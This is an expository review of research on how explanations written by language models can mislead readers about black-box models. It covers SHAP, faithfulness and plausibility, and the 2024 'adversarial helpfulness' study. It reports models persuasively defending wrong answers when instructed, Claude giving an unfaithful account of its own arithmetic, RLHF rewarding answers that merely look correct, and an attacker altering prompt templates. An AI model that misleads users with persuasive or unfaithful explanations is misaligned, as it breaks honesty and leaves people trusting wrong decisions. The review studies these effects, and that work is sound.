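# Whether explanations written by language models can mislead people about a black-box model while seeming to help

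## How a language model comes to explain another model's decision

Banks, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and who needs treatment. Many of these models are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject". The input is a list of facts, called features, which for a loan application might include the applicant's savings, age, housing and employment. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit past cases with known answers. People don't write the resulting rule themselves, and they often can't interpret it.

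A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot see or understand. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or because a company owns it and keeps it secret. COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret in this way and takes more than 130 factors as input.

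Because a black-box model gives an answer without reasons, someone has to supply them later. A post hoc explanation is an account, written after the model has produced its output, of why it produced that output. Rudin insists that "explanation" here means an understanding of how the model works, not how the world works. For example, the statement "The model marked this applicant down for having no job" is about the model, so it can be false even if people without jobs do often fail to repay their loans.

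An explanation involves the model that makes a decision, the explainer that writes an account of it, and the reader. The explainer is increasingly a large language model, a program such as GPT-4 or Claude that generates text word by word. The appeal is mostly practical. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers took 68 seconds on average to write a two-line account of why an image classifier had made a mistake, but 5 seconds to read and rate a machine-written one. European data-protection law provides another motive because it requires "clear and plain language", which a chart of numbers does not provide.

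### What the explainer has to work with

A fluent paragraph looks much the same whatever its writer knew, so it matters what information the explainer had. Three situations recur.

In the simplest arrangement, the explainer receives the input and the answer but no information about how the model got from one to the other. The result is an input-output explanation. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement, in which a user gives a language model a problem and its answer and asks for an explanation, and nothing checks that the answer is right.

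Martens and colleagues used input-output explanations as a baseline. In one example, a classifier had labelled a photograph of a lighthouse as a missile. Given no information about the classifier's behaviour beyond that label, GPT-4 wrote that the classifier might have mistaken the tower's elongated shape for the silhouette of a missile. The researchers had also tested the classifier by blurring one part of the picture at a time, and the label changed when they blurred the cloud. When they gave GPT-4 this result, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a launch. The tower's shape may have mattered too, since the blurring test does not rule that out, but GPT-4 could not have found out about the cloud's effect without the test result. Across six such pictures, readers judged the explanations written without the test results at least as convincing as their own 66.8% of the time,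 compared with 75.4% for those written with them.

The explainer may instead receive the input, the answer and a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature that measures how much it pushed the prediction up or down. A separate program computes the numbers, and the language model puts them into prose. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a typical example, a system for energy data. Its language model gets the type of black-box model, a ranked list of the features that contributed most, the direction each one pushed, and scores for fidelity and stability.

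Finally, the deciding model may itself be a language model, in which case a user can ask it why it answered as it did. The reply, called a self-explanation, need not draw on the processing that produced the answer, even though both come from the same program. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. Claude correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had got there, it described the carry-the-1 method taught in schools, which is a valid way to add. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do addition on its own. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so this account of the two paths is partial.

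### Feature attributions and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method. SHAP starts from a base value, the output expected from the model before any features are known, and gives each feature a positive or negative contribution. The base value and the contributions add up exactly to the model's output.

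Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, provide a real case. Their model forecasts the weekly electricity use of a house near Paris, in kilowatt-hours, from the time of year, the number of public holidays and the consumption of the seven preceding weeks. For one week in November 2009 the figures, with the smaller contributions grouped together, were these:

| Part of the prediction | kWh |
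|---|---|
| Base value | 177.4 |
| Week of the year | +24.0 |
| Consumption one week and six weeks earlier | −25.3 |
| All other features together | −0.7 |
| Prediction | 175.4 |

This model outputs a quantity. The arithmetic is the same for a classifier, except that the contributions add up to its score for a class.

To find each feature's contribution, SHAP in effect reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order can matter. For example, a hypothetical lender's model might have an expected score of 20 when nothing is known about an applicant, 20 when only a high income or only a lack of debts is known, and 60 when both are known. If income is revealed first, it adds nothing and the lack of debts adds 40; in the opposite order, income adds the 40. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each feature contributes 20, which together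 with the starting score of 20 makes 60.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the prediction meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof leaves open what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different definitions give very different results, and that some give credit to features the model never uses. For example, suppose a model uses only income, and postcode is correlated with income. Under such a definition, learning the postcode first changes the expected score, so postcode gets a contribution. An explainer that works from SHAP values therefore has real evidence about the model, but that evidence depends on choices the reader will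 probably never hear about.

Turning numbers into prose adds its own risks. For the November forecast, GPT-4o wrote that seasonal factors had raised the figure "slightly", although the week of the year was the largest single contribution. It added that the reader could reasonably trust the prediction, give or take 25 kWh. The house used 208.2 kWh, almost 33 more than the forecast. This miss proves little by itself, because the margin matches the model's typical past error and actual use will fall outside it fairly often. But SHAP values divide up the model's output and contain no information on whether that output is correct, and GPT-4o put its advice on trust in the same short list as the attribution. A language model can also misstate the data it is given. In an example that Martens and colleagues print, GPT-4 had the full data on a rejected loan applicant but wrote that he lived in his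 own house, when the data listed him as renting.

### What a reader may want to know

How good an explanation is depends on what the reader wants from it. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies of people's understanding of models and found that the studies measured three things: whether people get the right answer to the task, whether they grasp how the model maps inputs to outputs, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. A doctor or a loan officer mainly wants the right decision. A rejected applicant wants to know how the model decides and whether it made a mistake, so that they can appeal. An auditor has to establish whether the model's behaviour complies with the law.

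A reader given a single explained answer wants to know whether the answer is right, which features the model relies on, and what the model will do in other cases. Chen and colleagues treat the last two as measures of one thing. They are worth separating because a person can often predict a model correctly from a false idea of how it works.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model learned to output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten new photographs with the model's answers, eight of which were correct. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using.

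Suppose a language model sees only a photograph and the classifier's correct label, and writes that the long muzzle and pale eyes mark the animal as a wolf. This is true of the animal, but it leads the reader to believe wrongly that the classifier relied on those features. That belief would still predict the classifier's output on eight of the ten test photographs. It would fail on the husky in the snow and the wolf on bare ground, the two cases where a warning would have been useful.

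A reader who knows that the model relies on snow, but not that it relies on light backgrounds in general, will mispredict its answer for a husky standing on pale sand. That reader also still has to look at the animal to check whether the label "wolf" is correct. Chen and colleagues make the general point that an explanation derived from the model cannot by itself expose the model's errors, because the reader needs some knowledge of the task to compare it with. The students had such knowledge. Once the researchers showed them which parts of each photograph had influenced the model's answer, 25 of the 27 named the snow and only three still trusted the model. Those explanations were highlighted patches of image, computed from the classifier's behaviour without a language model.

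An explanation can mislead people about the answer, the model, or both, and evidence on one question does not settle the other.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about machine-written explanations runs as follows.

1. The explainer often lacks access to the reasons behind the model's answer.
2. It writes a convincing account anyway.
3. Readers judge the account by how it sounds.
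4. So trust in the model, and scores on tests of the explanation or of the task, rise without a better understanding of the model.

The first premise holds for input-output explanations because of how they are made. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this point about separate text generators trained on written explanations. These generators favour plausibility, meaning how convincing an account is to people, and don't guarantee faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model relied on. The premise is weaker for self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted another model's answers on similar cases, with and without that model's explanation. Depending on the model family, self-explanations produced 30 to 36% of the possible improvement in these predictions, while explanations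 from an outside model that had given the same answer produced 28 to 33%. A model's access to its own processing therefore helped somewhat, but most of the benefit was available without it.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from Ajwani and colleagues' work on adversarial helpfulness, in which an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. But they instructed their models to convince an audience, and ordinary users seldom ask models to do that.

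The third premise is about people, so only studies of people can establish it. Experiments on models can show that a more fluent explanation may be less informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a stiff template quoting the most influential sentence of a passage improved a language model's predictions of another model's answers by 10 to 17 percentage points. Evidence rewritten by a language model as fluent prose improved them by about 2 points.

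The findings on the fourth premise conflict. Lukassen and colleagues, who used language models in place of human readers, report that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where ordinary self-explanations did not improve prediction. Models specially trained to explain themselves wrote confident, specific accounts that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Mayne and colleagues found a clear benefit on yes-or-no questions about tabular data.

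The fourth premise does not follow from the other three alone. An explainer with no access to a model's reasons can still guess them correctly if the model relies on what a sensible person would. The guess is wrong for models like the snow detector, and readers are unlikely to notice, because an explanation that cites muzzles and eyes would be correct for a good classifier. The harm from input-output explanations therefore depends on how often models in use rely on something readers would not expect.

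## What counts as an adversarially helpful explanation

Ajwani and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look correct. One of their examples is a quiz question about what the government sometimes has too much of, with the options Canada, trouble, city, control and water. The expected answer is presumably "control", but the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo defend "trouble". It wrote that governments sometimes have too much trouble dealing with conflicts and challenges, that this can hold up decisions, and that "trouble" was definitely correct. The remarks about governments are true enough, but they answer a different question, about what governments find difficult.

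Under this definition, the answer must be wrong, and the explanation must make it look more correct to the reader than it did before. Whether the explanation does this depends partly on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The same explanation can therefore be adversarially helpful for a patient but harmless for a doctor.

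The definition does not mention the model that produced the answer. In Ajwani and colleagues' experiment there was no such model, because the researchers picked the wrong answers themselves and gave them to the explainer. The explanations therefore could not misdescribe how a model had decided, though they could still persuade people of something false.

In a wider sense of the term, an explanation is adversarially helpful if it raises people's trust in a model, or their accuracy on a task, while giving them a false idea of what the model relies on. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) does not use the term, but it describes how a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive a user into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not follow.

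An explanation can fit the narrow sense without fitting the wide one, since it can make a wrong answer convincing by reporting the model's real reasons. It can also fit only the wide sense, because the answer may be right. Writers sometimes switch between the two senses. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish a wrong prediction with a faithful explanation from a convincing explanation that misstates what influenced the model. They then illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with research in which people found explanations of wrong answers persuasive, and give "adversarial helpfulness" as the term for this. But the fact that people were persuaded does not show whether the explanations misreported the model.

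### Four combinations of answer and reasons

Suppose a lender's classifier relies only on how long an applicant has held their current job. It approves a nurse and an engineer, each with ten years in the same post. The nurse has small debts and repays the loan. The engineer has a high salary but even higher debts, and defaults. "Approve" was therefore the right answer for the nurse and the wrong one for the engineer. A loan officer could read any of these explanations:

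| | Reason true of the model | Reason false of the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer (nurse)** | "Ten years in the same job." Harms nobody in this case. | "Small debts." Misleads auditors and future applicants about the model. Tests of simulatability would notice. |
| **Wrong answer (engineer)** | "Ten years in the same job." Harms the lender and the engineer if it persuades the officer. False trust would notice. | "A high salary." Does both kinds of harm. Each measure would notice one of them. |

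Simulatability is how well someone can predict the model's output on other inputs. An officer who has read that the nurse got the loan because of her small debts will expect the classifier to reject the same nurse with large debts, but it will still approve her. Mayne and colleagues measured how much such predictions improved. However, an explanation can match every output of a model and still misstate what the model relies on.

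False trust is the share of wrong answers among those a reader judged correct. The officer's acceptance of the engineer's loan counts as false trust whichever reason the officer read. The nurse's case does not count, because the answer the officer accepted was correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better explanations were at convincing users that an answer was correct, the worse those users became at detecting wrong answers.

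Average accuracy and trust ratings cannot replace these measures. If officers working alone are right 60% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, any text that makes them accept every output raises their accuracy by 30 points, but it also makes them accept all of the model's errors.

### How the notion differs from its neighbours

Ajwani and colleagues distinguish adversarial helpfulness from several familiar faults, most clearly from unfaithfulness, which they note does not depend on whether the answer is right. For example, "small debts" is an unfaithful explanation of the nurse's approval, though the approval was correct. "Ten years in the same job" is faithful in the engineer's case but may still persuade an officer to make a bad loan.

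Their contrast with hallucination, in which a language model produces text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, is less exact. The two categories overlap, but their description of adversarial helpfulness as a much smaller category, covering only texts that help people believe something incorrect, suggests that it is a kind of hallucination. GPT-4 hallucinated when it wrote that a rejected loan applicant owned his house, but that alone does not show that the rejection was wrong. Conversely, the defence of "trouble" needed no invented facts.

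Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they already believe. Ajwani and colleagues observe that an adversarially helpful explanation need not do this. The quiz example supports this point, since few people would have thought of "trouble" before reading the argument for it. But the two will often coincide. Someone who asks a language model why a wrong answer is right probably believes the answer already, so a persuasive reply will both flatter and mislead them. Herrewijnen and colleagues list sycophancy among the reasons that self-explanations are highly plausible.

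Overreliance, by contrast, is something readers do. An officer who approves the engineer's loan without opening the explanation is overrelying on the classifier, but the text did not cause this. If the officer reads a persuasive explanation and checks the debts anyway, there is no overreliance, although the same text may mislead colleagues. Adversarial helpfulness is a property of the text, but it depends on how the text tends to affect readers, so researchers cannot establish it from the wording alone.

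### Whether plausibility is a feature

The most debatable contrast is with plausibility. Ajwani and colleagues call plausibility a feature and adversarial helpfulness a bug. They say a plausible explanation is coherent with human reasoning, while an adversarially helpful one may be manipulative without being coherent.

Another of their examples fits this description. In one sentence, two boys in shorts and sandals are throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. A shorter sentence describes the same scene but leaves out the clothes and the path. The task is to decide whether the longer sentence entails the shorter one, contradicts it or does neither, and the right label is "entailment". Told to defend "neutral", GPT-4 wrote that the shorter sentence was an accurate summary but not a comprehensive one. This argument actually supports "entailment", because an accurate summary that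 leaves out details still follows from the original.

However, the contrast between plausibility and adversarial helpfulness depends on how plausibility is defined. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines it as how convincing an explanation is. By that definition, every adversarially helpful explanation is plausible to the readers it persuades, and the supposed feature and the supposed bug are the same quality in explanations of different answers.

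*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) uses "misleading explanations" only for plausible explanations of wrong decisions, which is close to the narrow sense ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). It argues that choosing explanation methods for their plausibility produces more of these explanations. It also proves a theorem about people whose chance of accepting a model's answer depends on how plausible the explanation is. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is right, a person working with the model cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

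To see why, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a person is right on 70% of any questions they answer themselves. If the explanations lead the person to accept 90% of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, 72 of the accepted answers are right. The person then gets 7 of the remaining 10, for a total of 79. That beats the 70 they would score alone, but copying the model would have scored 80. Now suppose the explanations are less convincing when the answer is wrong, so the person accepts 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The total rises to about 86.

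Plausibility is therefore useful only to the extent that it tracks correctness. An explainer that defends whatever answer it receives weakens this connection but doesn't necessarily destroy it, because some wrong answers are hard to defend. For example, Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible, for people or language models, to argue logically that one sentence contradicts another when the first actually follows from the second, and they left such cases out. The connection is also stronger for readers who know the subject, because bad arguments seem less plausible to them.

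Selecting for plausibility also filters out useful explanations. The 2023 paper gives the example of a classifier that recognises a bee by the flowers around it. People would rate the explanation "because of the flowers" poorly if they compared it with their own reasons for calling an insect a bee. But it shows them what the model relies on, and that the model may fail to recognise bees in other places, so the paper does not count implausible explanations of right decisions as misleading. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly concludes that a model's true mechanism may not be plausible to people, so a score based on what people already believe carries no useful information about that mechanism.

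### Right answers with invented reasons

"Small debts" does not describe how the lender's model decides, but it is at least a sensible reason to approve a loan. Invented reasons can also be wrong about the subject matter, in which case they also mislead people about the task itself.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of incorrect explanations on people sorting photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Of the 160 participants, one group worked alone. The others received correct labels from GPT-4o with no explanation, a correct explanation, or an explanation describing features of the wrong style. The researchers did not examine what GPT-4o had relied on to choose its labels, so the experiment bears on false explanations in general, not specifically on those that misrepresent the model's reasoning.

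People working alone classified 61% of the buildings correctly, compared with 88% for those who received only the labels. Accuracy was 86% with wrong explanations and 92.5% with correct ones. Trust in the AI was slightly higher with wrong explanations than with only the labels, at 47% of the scale against 45%.

The harm appeared when participants later described each style in their own words. Those who had read wrong explanations scored 55%, compared with 62% for those who had seen only labels. The researchers had also predicted that wrong explanations would make people worse at classifying new buildings without help, but the results did not support this. People who had read wrong explanations scored 63%, close to the labels-only group's 65%. Wrong explanations would have seemed helpful in an evaluation that compared them with no AI and measured only accuracy.

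A bad explanation can also make people reject a right answer. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 22 master's students logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers" because the other words were names of flowers. The chatbot gave the right answer but explained that the other words were colours. When the chatbot's answers were right, students did significantly worse on puzzles with misleading explanations than on puzzles with good ones, though the two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect". They call its counterpart, in which a persuasive explanation leads people to accept wrong advice, the "white-box paradox". This second effect is adversarial helpfulness in the narrow sense.

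An invented reason for a right answer is never adversarially helpful in the narrow sense, but it is in the wide sense if people trust the model more, or do better at the task, while misunderstanding what the model relies on.

### Wrong answers with true reasons

A faithful explanation of a wrong answer can expose the mistake or make the answer more convincing. If the classifier that detects snow labels a husky as a wolf and the explanation cites the snow, most readers will see that something is wrong. If the lender's model approves the engineer and the explanation cites ten years in the same job, the explanation is just as faithful to the model, but the reason sounds like a good one. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) likewise notes that a poor explanation of a wrong answer may alert people to the mistake, while one that looks credible enough may entice them to accept the answer.

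Making explanations more faithful would therefore fix the wide problem but only part of the narrow one. It exposes errors that come from reasons people recognise as bad, but does little about errors that come from acceptable-sounding reasons that fail in the case at hand. Errors of the second kind may be common in models that have learned sensible but incomplete rules.

### One-sided texts in which every sentence is true

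Suppose the officer reads that the engineer has a high salary, a degree and ten years with one employer. All of this is true, but the text leaves out the debts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that a system limited to true statements could still mislead by picking facts that support one side. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering", and *JANUS* (2026) draws on their research to study how language models distort matters without stating falsehoods. Ajwani and colleagues also observe that adversarially helpful explanations usually present truths selectively.

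Every usable explanation leaves things out, and Ajwani and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity is desirable in explanations people give. An omission therefore makes an explanation adversarially helpful only if the missing fact would have changed the reader's judgement. Knowing about the engineer's debts would have changed it, so the text that omits them is adversarially helpful in the narrow sense, although it contains no false sentence.

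The same test applies to statements about a model. If a classifier gives postcode a lot of weight and income a little, the statement "the model used income" is true. But a reader who takes income to be the main reason will misunderstand the model, so the explanation counts as misleading. Checking whether each sentence is true would miss both problems.

### Whether "adversarial" needs an adversary

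The word "adversarially" suggests that somebody intends the harm. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes dark patterns, which designers create to trick users, from pitfalls, which are harmful effects that nobody intended or foresaw. In its example of a pitfall, study participants watched videos of three robots crossing a hazardous field to fetch food. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently, and one showed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, while those without one thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. The researchers had presented the numbers in good faith and had expected neither reaction.

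Ajwani and colleagues classify adversarial helpfulness as a pitfall. That label is awkward because their prompt, like their other successful prompts, included an instruction to convince an audience, and someone trying to mislead people might write the same thing. The researchers meant the prompt to resemble ordinary use, in which someone unknowingly submits a wrong answer and asks for an explanation. But the experiment is better evidence of what explainers can do when instructed than of what they do by accident.

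*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) criticises this kind of inference, pointing out that many studies induce misleading behaviour on purpose and hope that their conclusions carry over to unintended behaviour. The paper also describes how the unintended kind could arise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. When an answer can look correct without being correct, the training rewards looking correct, and the model may learn to convince people when it is wrong, even if nobody wants users to be misled.

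Real adversaries could also exploit the effect. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) consider an attacker who leaves a model and its answers untouched and changes only how the explanations present wrong answers. The attacker might, for example, tamper with the prompt templates of a hospital's decision-support tool. In their study, people reported nearly the same trust in these explanations as in ordinary explanations of correct answers.

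A loan officer who makes a bad loan because of a persuasive explanation is misled whether or not anyone planned it, so the definition does not need an adversary. Intent matters more for the remedy, because designers who want to fix a pitfall can find it through better testing, while an attacker has to be kept out. Ehsan and Riedl add that a lack of intent does not excuse designers, and that anyone who knows of a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by using it deliberately. A lender would do this if it discovered that its explanations were hiding errors and kept using the explanations because they reassured customers.

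## The 2024 experiment that named the effect

Ajwani and colleagues' 2024 experiment used explanations written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and an early version of Claude. Newer models replaced all three long ago, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The design is worth examining closely because people often draw stronger conclusions from the study than its data support.

### How the researchers obtained the explanations

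The main test used 500 multiple-choice common-sense questions. For each one, Ajwani and colleagues picked by hand a "second-best answer" that they considered only slightly worse than the official one. For example, they chose "trouble" for the question about what the government has too much of. They skipped some very concrete questions because abstract ones seemed to them to give stronger effects, though they did not measure this. Both choices made an effect easier to find, so the results apply to near misses on fairly abstract questions, not to wrong answers in general.

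A second test used sentence pairs like the one about the boys throwing pebbles. The first sentence entailed the second in 300 pairs and contradicted it in another 300. The explainers had to defend the label "neutral" for every pair.

The explainers readily followed the instruction to convince an audience, and Ajwani and colleagues describe the safeguards as very weak, if they existed at all. The paper lists a fourth explainer, Cohere's Command, but gives no results for it.

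### What the crowd workers' ratings show

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each commonsense explanation. They first read the question and the wrong answer and rated how convincing the answer was. Then they read the explanation and rated the answer again. They could choose only 1 (another answer is obviously better), 3 (another answer is comparable and both are acceptable) or 5 (this answer is obviously the best). They also rated the explanation's fluency and factual correctness with the same three numbers.

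| Explainer | Convincing before | Convincing after | Gain | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 | 4.85 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 | 4.55 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 | 4.46 | 4.04 |

All three gains were statistically significant, but with 500 questions even a tiny gain can be significant. Ratings could change only in steps of two points, so a gain of 0.57 is equivalent to 28 or 29 of every 100 ratings rising one step and the rest staying the same. The equivalent is 5 in 100 for GPT-3.5 and 3 in 100 for Claude.

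GPT-4's larger gain is hard to interpret. Before reading any explanation, workers rated how convincing the wrong answers were at an average of 2.96 in GPT-4's group and 3.74 in GPT-3.5's. The explainer cannot have caused this difference, which is bigger than any of the gains. Even after reading GPT-4's explanations, workers found the answers less convincing than the other two groups had at the start. GPT-4 may have been more persuasive, or its group's ratings may have risen more because they started lower.

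The starting averages also show that the "wrong" answers were not very wrong, since a typical worker already thought such an answer was about as good as the best alternative. Persuading someone to prefer one of two defensible answers is less worrying than persuading them of something they would otherwise have rejected.

The same workers gave both ratings, and the second question asked how convinced they were "now". Some may have raised their rating because they thought the explanation was supposed to change their mind. The study had no comparison group that read irrelevant text between the two ratings, which would have shown how often this happened. It also had no explanations of right answers, so we can't tell whether the explainers were more convincing when the answer was right.

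The reporting also has problems. Ajwani and colleagues call the human ratings of individual questions "random" and give no measure of how well the workers agreed. In describing their method, they say that workers rated GPT-4's explanations, but their results cover all three explainers.

The fluency ratings are the clearest result, since all three averages were close to the maximum. Correctness ratings were also fairly high. A 3 on that scale meant one factual error, so workers typically noticed few false statements in these arguments for wrong answers.

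### The language models used as judges

The researchers repeated the ratings with three language models in place of the human readers. On the commonsense questions, explanations raised the average convincingness rating from 1.64 to 3.01 for Vicuna-33B and from 3.35 to 3.70 for WizardLM-70B. Mixtral-8x7B's average barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.59. WizardLM's ratings of "neutral" rose from 3.55 to 4.83 on the entailment pairs and from 3.71 to 4.95 on the contradiction pairs. Ajwani and colleagues conclude that the effect extends to language models.

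The printed scores are too odd to support firm conclusions. Each explainer has 27 average scores that depend on its explanations, covering convincingness after the explanation, fluency and correctness. On 26 of them, all three explainers have identical figures to two decimal places, although they wrote different texts. Either someone copied the numbers across by mistake or the judges hardly responded to what they read. The second is plausible, because Mixtral gave every entailment pair a 3 after the explanation. Vicuna gave the commonsense explanations an average of 1.30 for fluency, close to the score for broken text, while people gave them at least 4.46. No judge's ratings correlated significantly with those of the human workers.

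### Which persuasion strategies the explainers used

To find out what made the explanations persuasive, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a list of ten strategies and asked it which ones each explanation used. On the commonsense questions, the most common strategies were stressing the advantages of the chosen answer over the others (79 to 90% of explanations, depending on the explainer), selecting favourable evidence (67 to 79%) and selecting favourable facts (67 to 72%). On the sentence pairs, 92 to 95% of explanations reinterpreted the question, and 62 to 78% expressed exaggerated confidence. Appeals to authority and analogies were rare throughout.

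The instructions account for some of this. The researchers asked the explainers to call the answer definitely correct and to say why the others were wrong, which encourages confident wording and comparisons between answers. They acknowledge the link between the instructions and the confidence. Explanations of right answers are selective too, so these counts cannot identify deceptive text without comparable counts for right answers.

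The counts also depend on which list of techniques GPT-4 Turbo was given. With the shorter list, it found "reframing the question" in more than 90% of explanations of the sentence pairs. With a different list of 40 techniques, it found "framing" in at most 9%, though the two lists define these terms differently. The longer list also included false information and misrepresentation, and GPT-4 Turbo found each in at most 4% of the explanations. These low rates fit the workers' correctness ratings and suggest that the explainers relied mostly on selection and emphasis.

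Ajwani and colleagues did not test whether explanations that used a given strategy moved ratings more. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for confident language in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People in their experiment took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude used more extreme words, such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage over human persuaders. However, DeepSeek v3 used such words even more often and was less persuasive than Claude, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

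### The path-finding task

Ajwani and colleagues also asked whether the models argue for wrong answers by working through a chain of reasoning. They treated an explanation as a path from a question to an answer and tested whether the models could find a path to a different answer.

Each problem described a graph in text. From a starting point called "root", separate branches led to answers labelled with letters. The path to answer A might be root → 0_1 → 0_2 → A. To support answer C instead, the model would have to return root → 2_1 → 2_2 → C. Graphs with more branches also had longer paths. With B branches there are B × (B − 1) ways to switch from one answer to another, so three branches give six problems.

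The models did worse as the graphs grew. Names like 2_1 and 2_2 reveal which points share a branch, so the researchers ran the task again with random characters as names. The success rate of every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fell to zero. They infer that persuasive explanations depend on more than logical deduction, and that a model that cannot handle an argument's structure can still use its wording.

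The task is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. GPT-4, whose explanations produced the largest gain in ratings, was one of the models that could find the paths. Because the task uses random characters, a model can't draw on meaning as it can when it writes about governments or pebbles, so it might fail the task and still reason adequately about familiar subjects. The graph also always contains a valid path to the other answer, whereas there is often no valid argument for a wrong answer, and the explainer has to include an invalid step.

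*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) shows more directly how this happens. Language models received a wrong answer to a math problem and had to write out reasoning that a student might have followed to reach it. The models repeatedly solved the problem correctly, then added an unjustified step to get the required answer. One model correctly derived 18, then changed its calculation to get 36. In another case, a model correctly found 10, then subtracted something for no reason to get 4. A reader who judged the text by its competent beginning, without checking the final step, might not notice the problem.

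### Later experiments with better comparisons

The 2024 study shows that it was easy to get commercial models to write fluent arguments for wrong answers, and that these arguments shifted people's ratings somewhat. Later experiments with newer models support this, and several include a comparison with right answers, which the 2024 study lacked.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, come closest to repeating the 2024 experiment. They took 50 questions about social situations and 50 about general knowledge. The general-knowledge questions came from the same collection on which Ajwani and colleagues based theirs. For each question they used the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, to avoid the bias of hand-picking wrong answers that are almost right. GPT-4o wrote an argument that each answer was plausible. Five people then rated the answer from 1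 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, no argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social questions, argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| General knowledge, no argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge, argument for the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

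The arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible, narrowing the difference between them by over 40%. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer leads readers to question whether it is obvious. Part of the change may have arisen because the two sets of ratings were collected at different times. But the direction of the argument also affected the ratings. People who read an argument against a wrong answer rated it 1.85 on the social questions and 1.96 on general knowledge, around 0.9 points lower than people who read an argument for it.

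The researchers also collected ratings from 17 language models. Arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's, and also raised the models' ratings of right answers. An experiment that used only LLM judges would have exaggerated the rise in people's ratings of wrong answers and missed the fall in their ratings of right ones.

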